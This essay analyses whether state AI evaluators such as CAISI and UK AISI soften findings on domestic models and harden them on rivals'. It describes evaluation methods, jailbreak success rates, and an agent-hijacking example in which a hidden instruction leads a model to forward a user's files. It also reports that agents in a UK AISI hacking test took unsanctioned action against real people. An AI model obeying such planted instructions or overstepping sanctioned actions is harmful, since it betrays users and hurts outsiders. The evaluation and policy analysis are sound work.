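# Incentives of government AI testers to understate domestic risks and overstate rivals' risks

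## Which governments test AI models, and how

Since late 2023, several governments have set up offices that test advanced AI models. Their staff give a model tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network or answering questions about dangerous pathogens, then report what it can do and how readily it would do it for someone with bad intentions. A state evaluator is a body that does this work and that a government owns, funds or directs. The larger ones test both domestic and foreign models, and their governments have a stake in both results. A domestic developer may be a big exporter and a supplier to the armed forces, while a foreign developer may come from a country the government treats as a rival. These interests raise the suspicion that state evaluators understate the risks of domestic models and overstate those of foreign ones. Assessing that suspicion requires knowing who the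 testers are, what they can demand, and which parts of a test depend on someone's choices.

### The testing bodies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it its present role of testing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, and defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the office's name as of late 2026, uses almost the same wording. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary and has no power to compel anyone. *Making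 CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news outlet Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. No statute sets out its duties, which leaves it exposed to whoever runs the administration. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) posted the text of a bill that would write the centre into law.

Other parts of the US government also test models. CAISI leads a taskforce on national security testing that included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides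 which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, though a legal analysis on Mondaq argued that staying out might hurt a company. The White House accord that six US companies signed in September 2026 also consists of voluntary commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Commerce Department does have one binding power, export control, which it used in 2026 against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI's tests had little influence on that decision, according to Transformer.

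The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its minister. Transformer reported that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Like CAISI, it lacks direct regulatory powers and works by agreement with developers. It has influence in other ways, such as through its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre and the documents that developers publish alongside new models. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed weaknesses that UK AISI found in their recent models, but none found by CAISI.

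China has no single government body for testing AI models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs benchmarks and certification schemes and advises the ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the Shanghai government, publishes risk assessments of Chinese and foreign models and also builds its own models. Neither institute can order a company to submit a model.

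The standards committee TC260 writes China's national cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI, but does not test models itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires developers to pass a security assessment and file their models before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, and TC260's standards describe what to test. The requirement applies to services offered inside China. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content, so it differs from a test of hacking or biological knowledge.

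Smaller countries mostly take part in testing through an international network of AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the network's three published joint tests and records what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks and translations, but the review found no record of it running a model.

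### Some vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 285 hacking puzzles scored by the share a model solves. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with misuse, for example by making a chatbot refuse to write ransomware. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself (model-level safeguards) and put others around it (system-level safeguards), such as a filter that blocks replies about nerve agents.

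A jailbreak is a wording that lets a user get past a model's safeguards, such as a request for ransomware presented as a scene in a novel. In agent hijacking, a stranger attacks the user through a model that acts on the user's behalf with tools like email. For example, the stranger hides an instruction in a message, and the model reads it and forwards the user's files to the stranger.

Capability findings describe what a model can do, while safeguard findings describe how well it refuses or resists misuse. The same model can look alarming on one and reassuring on the other, and a summary can emphasize either.

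### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is detailed enough to follow the work from start to finish. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the language model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (weights) and run it. CAISI stated no rule for picking it, but the choice is easy to understand. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and UK AISI also examined it in UK AISI's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability.

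CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It did not use Z.ai's online service, and warned that tests through that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, so CAISI queried their models through an API, which lets outside programs use a model online.

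CAISI reported results on nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and added private tests of hijacking and safeguards. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but its questions may be in a model's training data. Keeping a test private reduces that risk but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Two of CAISI's software results show how much the choice of test matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0, a gap of about six points. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0, a gap of about 36 points. Leaked questions could explain the difference between the gaps, as could a harder test that separates strong models better, but outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to find out.

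A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not draw it out. Drawing out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, depends on many small settings. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. For tasks that take many steps, CAISI put each model in a standard loop in which it reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The limit was 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and between 500,000 and one million tokens (word fragments, weighted by type) on the other multi-step tests. CAISI also switched off system-level safeguards when testing the American models' capabilities, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. It acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend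 to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such settings. A tester who wanted a model to look weaker could put less effort into elicitation without falsifying any published figure.

Scoring is mechanical for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but safeguards take more judgment. CAISI had other AI models judge whether a reply fully complied with a harmful request. In the hacking test, it gave each model 30 harmful requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as much as a detailed right one.

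To get from separate scores to a single ranking, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, here from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it will succeed about 91 per cent of the time. Because the formula treats ability as one quantity, the score of a model that is good at mathematics and poor at software depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included.

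The choice of comparison models matters as much as the choice of tests. CAISI's capability tables compare GLM-5.2 with three leading American models and one other Chinese model. For the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' system-level filters on, as they are for the public, and ran the Chinese models without added filters, as they would be if a company hosted them itself. The comparison is fair for such a company, but less informative for customers of Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which may have its own filters.

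CAISI then had to choose which findings from its 21 pages to put in a few summary bullet points. The summary includes the finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with building software exploits, but the finding that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak, appears only later in the report. The summary also includes the favorable finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

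The last step is deciding whether to publish. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to its public notice (CAISI 2026). The report includes Z.ai's stock market value as of July 17, so the text could still be changed between those dates. CAISI has no statutory basis and therefore no statutory duty to publish. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June. Two came out in July, both of Chinese models.

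### Unequal access to open and closed models

Z.ai could not refuse the test or delay the report. But the company, or any university with enough computing power, can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights and dispute the figures.

Developers of closed models decide who gets access to them and in what form, as Adan and colleagues note, so governments have to negotiate. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for tests before and after a model's release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Benefits to the tester include early access and, where the developer agrees, a version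 without the outer filters. But the developer can end the agreement, and outsiders who want to repeat the test can use only the public version.

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Avoiding undue influence from the developer is much easier when the model is open-weight. However, Adan and colleagues count funding as infrastructure, so a government that pays for the tests can also compromise their independence, whether or not the model is open-weight.

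The White House's testing framework of August 2026 widened the difference between how American and Chinese models are tested. It covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would know the details, and the text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The leading closed models are mostly American and the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the framework largely separates models by nationality, whether or not anyone intended it. American models go through voluntary, partly classified tests before release. Chinese models are tested after release, which requires no consent, and anyone can partly repeat those tests.

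Some cases fall in between. When CAISI and the UK AISI tested Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched the model but was not due to release its weights for some days. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. Chinese testers have the same difficulty with most leading American models, whose weights they cannot download.

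### Who relies on the results

Companies choosing a model are the largest group of users. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, according to a November report by committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company that trusts an exaggerated warning about a Chinese model pays more for an American one it did not need. If the tester understates a weakness in the American model, the company builds that weakness into its products.

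Legislators use the same evidence to make rules that are hard to undo. The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and which took years and billions of dollars to remove. A mild test result for a dangerous model lets the same problem happen again, while a harsh result for a safe one leads Congress to spend money and block cheap software unnecessarily.

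Part of CAISI's task is to assess international AI competition, and it works with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Export-control officials have a particular interest in estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones, because these help them judge whether limits on chip sales are working. Overestimating the gap makes the controls look more effective than they are, while underestimating it could lead officials to tighten controls that already work or to give up on them.

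Few governments can run a full set of tests on a frontier model. The rest must rely on the findings of those that can, often with no means of checking them. Any bias among American, British or Chinese testers then affects the purchasing rules and security advice of countries that have no part in the rivalry.

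## What national bias in testing is, and how to reason about it

National bias is a systematic difference in findings that depends on the developer's nationality rather than the model's properties. Softening means reporting a domestic model's risk as lower than the evidence warrants, including by omission, and hardening means reporting a foreign model's risk as higher than the evidence warrants. A tester can do either without the other.

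A tester's error is the risk it reports minus the risk the evidence warrants. National bias is its average error on foreign models minus its average error on domestic ones. A tester that overstates every model's risk by ten points on a hundred-point scale is wrong every time but has a national bias of zero. A tester that overstates foreign risks by six points and understates domestic ones by four has a national bias of ten points, even though each of its reports is more accurate than the first tester's.

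Anyone who accuses a state evaluator of bias needs a baseline to compare its results with, such as an outsider's rerun of the same test. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. They object that many studies of how models treat different countries never specify what an unbiased answer would be. Where no right answer existed, they built a substitute from countries' votes in the UN Security Council.

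### Other reasons for a gap

Luck alone can produce a gap. The hacking test ExploitBench has 41 tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each, its score will typically be off by about eight percentage points. These errors favor no country in the long run, so only a consistent pattern is evidence of bias. An unbiased tester will err in the same direction on three tests in a row about one time in four, but on ten in a row only one time in 512.

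A gap in results can also reflect a real difference between models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This may be because DeepSeek put less work into safeguards. National bias would be only the part of the gap that would disappear if CAISI had treated both groups the same way.

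Some gaps come from a tester's instructions. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's tasks include looking for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. CAISI therefore counted misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' replies, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. Its key findings don't include a count of misleading narratives that favor Washington. Staff who carry out such an instruction accurately are not biased, but readers still learn more about one country's faults than the other's, and whoever wrote the instruction is responsible for that.

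A sincere but mistaken belief is the hardest case for an outsider to distinguish from bias. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain why in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. People who believe something because they want it to be true respond to new information much as people with good grounds for the belief do. For example, an analyst who has tested several Chinese models with poor safeguards will expect the same of the next one, search harder for failures and distrust a clean result. That expectation may be wrong even though the analyst has no wish for a particular answer.

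Little and Nunnari get around the problem by varying the order of the information, which should make no difference to someone who weighs it rationally. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. In another experiment, people only evaluated a proposition, and learning early which party backed it had no such effect. A testing office could use the same design by having some analysts score a model's replies before learning who built it and others after.

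The remedy depends on whether an error is an honest mistake or comes from a motive, because more tests of a particular model should correct an honest mistake about it but will do much less to correct a motivated one.

### The swap test

The swap test is to ask whether the same evidence would have produced the same finding if the developer's nationality were reversed. Psychologists have long tested political partisans in the same way. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) traces this approach to the principle of invariance, that irrelevant changes in how information is presented should not change the judgment. The paper pooled 51 experiments in which people judged matched information that either supported or challenged their politics, and found bias of about the same size among American liberals and conservatives.

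Experts fail the test too, rating a study's methods lower when they dislike its results. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a behaviorist psychology journal to assess a short manuscript on whether rewards reduce children's interest in a task. For some reviewers, Mahoney switched the labels on two curves so that the results counted against behaviorism. Reviewers who saw the welcome results rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average, while those who saw the unwelcome results rated the identical methods 2.4. The groups had only about 15 people each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

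Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that switching the label in such designs changes more than people's motives, and that the other changes may explain the different judgments. For example, a behaviorist with years of evidence for behaviorism has some reason to suspect that a contrary experiment went wrong. Ditto and colleagues concede that nobody can completely rule out this kind of explanation. They consider it less plausible when the two versions match closely and when people judge the quality of the evidence rather than its conclusion.

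The objection has some force in AI testing, because nationality is sometimes relevant. A developer's country is evidence about whether its home government could make it hand over users' data, so swapping the country should change the answer. But the country is irrelevant to whether a model writes working ransomware on request, once the tester has the model's replies. The swap test therefore works best on narrow questions, such as whether the tester would have tried as many jailbreaks, judged the same reply harmful, and put the same result in the summary if the developer were from the other country.

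Asking such concrete questions also seems to work better than telling people to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which prompting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their judgments more than instructing them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Critics of a testing office should ask themselves the same questions. In a survey of 951 Americans by Ditto and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans each thought the average member of the other party was more biased than the average member of their own.

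### Bias without a false number

Every choice in an evaluation, from picking the model to writing the summary, leaves room for bias even if each published figure is accurate. A tester who wants a rival country to look bad can test that country's model with the weakest safeguards. Having to state a reason for the selection makes this harder. For its study of open-weight models, UK AISI said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the open-weight model best at hacking when it was released.

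The choice of method can matter even more. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams of researchers who used the same data to answer the same question, whether immigration affects public support for social programs. According to an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the teams tried 1,253 statistical models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau reported that teams tended to find what suited their own views on immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, showed that this link depends on a coding error, which in effect left out four teams' 80 results that contradicted the link. The study is therefore weak evidence that ideology moved the results. But the teams reached opposite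 answers from the same data, so a biased analyst could have chosen a method that gave the answer they wanted.

Testers also choose how to access a model. In the tests for *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the rate of silent filtering by the companies hosting the models ranged from zero to 79 per cent. If only the domestic models are tested with their filters on, the filters will cause part of the difference in results. Trying harder to elicit capabilities from some models than from others has a similar effect and leaves less evidence.

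Scoring can favor one side without anyone intending it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) trained two copies of a small model, one on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had GPT-4o and Claude judge the copies' replies to about 800 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7 per cent of the time, but Claude preferred it only 39.1 per cent of the time. The two judges had nearly the same public rating, and neither was instructed to favor a side.

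CAISI also uses AI models as judges, and some models treat countries differently. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), five of six models showed a clear bias towards their home country when they rated its press freedom. This is a reason to distrust AI judges on political content such as party narratives, but less reason to distrust them on whether a piece of malware runs. Human scorers are not a safe alternative if they know what they are scoring. A review of biology experiments found results 27 per cent stronger when researchers could tell which samples they were testing, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015).

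People also check unwelcome results more carefully. An accidental misprint in Mahoney's manuscript had eight children divided into equal groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who read unwelcome results, 71 per cent noticed the error, compared with 25 per cent of those who read welcome ones. A testing office that reruns every surprising failure by a domestic model, but accepts a rival's failures at the first attempt, will correct mistaken failures only in the domestic model's record.

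A tester can do most of these things in good faith. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, accept that evaluators will have values and views about AI, and ask only that these not determine the findings in advance. They warn that such views can unconsciously affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. A test can therefore be biased even if nobody lied.

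### Selective publication

Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others, so that the public record is misleading even if each figure is accurate. Suppose a government office tests ten domestic models and ten from a rival country, and four in each group fail. The office publishes all ten reports on the rival's models but only the six on domestic models that passed. The sixteen published reports give a failure rate of 40 per cent for the rival's models (four of ten) and zero for domestic ones (none of six), although the two groups did equally well.

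Each of the sixteen reports would pass the swap test, because the office ran every test properly and described it honestly. The office fails the swap test only when someone applies it to the decision to publish. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of country bias in language models, compares a model's responses to matched tasks about two countries and counts a refusal for only one of them as unequal treatment. By the same principle, an office that stays silent only about domestic failures treats the two groups unequally.

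Readers can't tell that reports are missing unless they know how many tests took place. If they knew that the office had tested ten domestic models, they would notice that four reports were missing and conclude that the true failure rate was between zero and 40 per cent.

Random error favors nobody if every result is published, but selective publication can turn it into bias. Chatbot Arena is an example from commercial AI testing. It ranks models by having people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it let a few favored companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Entering several versions can help even when they are identical, because each score is partly luck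 and the company can publish only the highest.

### "Behind" and "dangerous"

If capability findings (what a model can do) suggest that a rival is behind, politicians can use them to argue for buying domestic models and to claim that export controls work. If safeguard findings (how well a model resists misuse) suggest that the rival is dangerous, politicians can use them to argue for bans and tighter rules. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made both points, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

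A model can lag behind its rivals and still be dangerous. Kimi K3, for example, was well behind the leading models at cyberattacks but could still help someone break into a small, poorly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI found that it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

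The danger to the public depends on both kinds of finding, so *FUSE* separates the chance that a model complies from the severity of what it then produces. One model might comply with 90 per cent of harmful requests and succeed at 10 per cent of the tasks, while another complies with 10 per cent and succeeds at 90 per cent. If compliance and success are independent, each gives a criminal useful help 9 per cent of the time. But the second becomes far more dangerous if the criminal finds a working jailbreak. A report covering only refusals would make the second model look much safer, while one covering only ability would make the first look much safer.

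The distinction also affects what a biased result would look like. A government gains from exaggerating a rival model's hacking ability if it wants to raise alarm, and from understating it if it wants to advertise its own lead. A single capability finding can serve both purposes. For example, CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still lagged behind the leading American ones. A critic can call any result biased unless they specify in advance which direction of bias they expect.

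### How far to discount a tester's word

A reader who suspects a tester of bias need not ignore its reports. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the discount:

P(dangerous | warning) = P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(warning).

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any test results, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 safe. A neutral tester detects 90 per cent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the safe ones. That gives 270 correct warnings and 70 false ones, so a model that receives a warning has a 79 per cent chance of being dangerous (270 out of 340). Suppose a hardening tester detects just as many dangerous models but raises a false alarm on 40 per cent of the safe ones. It gives 280 false warnings, so its warning raises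 the chance of danger to only 49 per cent (270 out of 550).

A softening tester might detect only half of the dangerous models and raise false alarms on just 2 per cent of the safe ones. It issues 150 correct warnings and 14 false ones, so its rare warnings are highly credible and raise the chance of danger to 91 per cent. Its clean results are much less credible. Of the 836 models it clears, 150 are dangerous, or 18 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent of those the neutral tester clears.

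| Tester | Dangerous models detected | False alarms on safe models | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 79% | 4.5% |
| Hardening | 90% | 40% | 49% | 6.7% |
| Softening | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

The inputs are illustrative, not estimates of any real tester's record. In practice a reader will not know which kind of tester wrote a report. Someone who thinks a neutral and a hardening tester equally likely should average the two false alarm rates, which gives 25 per cent. A warning then raises the chance of danger to 61 per cent.

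A finding against interest, meaning a result that hurts the government or developer whose favor the tester depends on, deserves extra weight. The clearest case is a warning about a domestic model from a tester that tends to soften its findings. A clean result for a rival's model from a hardening tester can be equally strong evidence, but not always. In the table, it is slightly weaker evidence than a clean result from a neutral tester, because the hardening tester misses as many dangerous models and clears fewer safe ones. If its eagerness to find fault also raised its detection rate to 98 per cent, a clean result would leave only a 1.4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

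Political scientists and economists have studied the same effect in other kinds of advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that when an adviser with a known leaning recommends the unexpected, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. In the model in Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), a newspaper endorses the Democrat if its information about the candidates favors the Democrat strongly enough, and right-leaning newspapers have a higher threshold. Their formula implies that, for newspapers one standard deviation to either side of the center, a Democratic endorsement from the right-leaning newspaper moves a reader's estimate about five times as far as one from the left-leaning newspaper.

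Their data on the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections support this. Unsurprising endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1 per cent of voters and surprising ones up to 3 per cent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008). Voters, at least, seem to discount unsurprising endorsements somewhat on their own.

To apply the rule to AI testers, we need to know where their interest lies, which is often unclear. A report that a Chinese model has nearly caught up embarrasses an American official who has boasted of a lead, but helps one who wants stricter export controls. Sometimes the tester's own reputation is at stake. UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. This is some evidence that the institute is candid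 about its own mistakes, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat a failure by a national champion, a domestic company whose commercial success the government regards as a national interest.

The discount applies only to what readers must take on trust. Once an outsider has reproduced a score, the first tester's motives no longer matter for that score, though they still matter for the choice of benchmark and for any results the tester withheld.

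## Why a government tester might go easy on domestic developers

The argument that state evaluators soften their findings on domestic models has four premises:

1. A government gains when its national champions succeed.
2. Its testers depend on that government and on the developers for money, leadership, staff and access to models.
3. Testing leaves a lot to the testers' discretion.
4. People tend to use discretion in favor of those they depend on.

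The third is hard to dispute because an evaluation involves so many choices. The other three need checking against a real office. CAISI is the best documented, though much of the public information about its recent history comes from anonymous officials.

### What the government gains

CAISI both tests American AI and promotes it. Under the Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement, it must resist burdensome foreign regulation, serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". If CAISI found that an American model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, publishing the finding would warn the public but also give European regulators an argument for the kind of rules CAISI is supposed to oppose. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some members of Congress have considered moving the office to another department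 because Commerce's main mission is economic growth.

The British government has less reason to go easy on developers. Most of the leading models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, so a bad result harms British interests less, although the government does want those companies to invest in the country.

A government that wants its domestic AI developers to succeed abroad still needs to know what their models can do, because it runs networks that hackers attack and uses the models itself. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The government's interest in these developers' success is therefore a reason to expect testers to soften mainly what they publish, and less what they tell officials in private.

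### Money, leadership, staff and access

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund adds another $10 million over two years, according to Transformer. Its staff include former employees of companies it tests. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led alignment research at OpenAI.

CAISI also needs developers' cooperation. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version, so CAISI has a reason not to embarrass developers. But a company that refused to cooperate would risk losing officials' goodwill and perhaps government contracts, which limits developers' leverage.

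Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that on May 11 the link led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The press had already covered the agreements, so the removal hid little, and without a stated reason it is weak evidence of anything.

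The changes of leadership are better evidence of who controls the office. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days after he started, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Press accounts are the only source for that motive, and they don't attribute it to a named official.

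Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, and an unnamed department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The director of NIST took over as acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

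By then, the White House seems to have been managing CAISI more directly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized an October story by The Information. A White House official had told the news site that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, added that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

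These sources are all unnamed, but they include people from the White House and the Commerce Department as well as former officials, and their accounts broadly agree. The official explanation was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which may well be true. Either way, CAISI's staff now have good reason to think that the White House can choose their boss and their reporting line. This strongly supports the premise that testers depend on their government, but it does not show that they favor developers. If the director was removed because he used to work for Anthropic, the removal is unlikely to have been meant to help Anthropic.

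### Regulatory capture

The best-known theory of why officials favor the companies they oversee is regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors and fix prices, and politicians need votes and money. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will organize and pay for these favors, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars will not organize to stop them. For example, in the early 1930s, American states tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads had less to fear from trucking competition.

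Interests in AI are lopsided in the same way, with a handful of rich developers and a large public that knows little about model testing. But CAISI cannot give subsidies or keep anyone out of the market. At most, it can give a developer a good report or withhold a bad one.

In early June 2026, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This request is poor evidence of capture. On Stigler's theory, a company would make it if it expected the tester to be friendly, or if it thought testing would burden smaller competitors more. But a company that expects to pass honest tests would also want a respected outsider to run them.

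Later economists and political scientists narrowed the theory. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman argued that politicians weigh an industry's support against everyone else's, so the industry rarely gets all it wants. If so, a tester should become less lenient when voters fear AI. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They asked for evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had deliberately worked to cause this.

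The public record on CAISI does not meet that standard. The White House and the Commerce Department made the reported decisions about its directors, reporting line and publications, and there is little evidence of what developers did to obtain those decisions. The record fits political control better than capture. A captured tester would go easy on developers even when the administration disliked them, whereas a politically controlled one would treat developers according to the administration's likes and dislikes.

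### What CAISI has published about American models

Only two full evaluations of American models appear to have become public. Both date from the Biden administration, when the American and British institutes tested models together. They are UK AISI's *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 2024) and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 2024). The two institutes and Singapore's also ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through three benchmarks that autumn, but NIST described this as practice in joint testing, not an attempt to produce new results.

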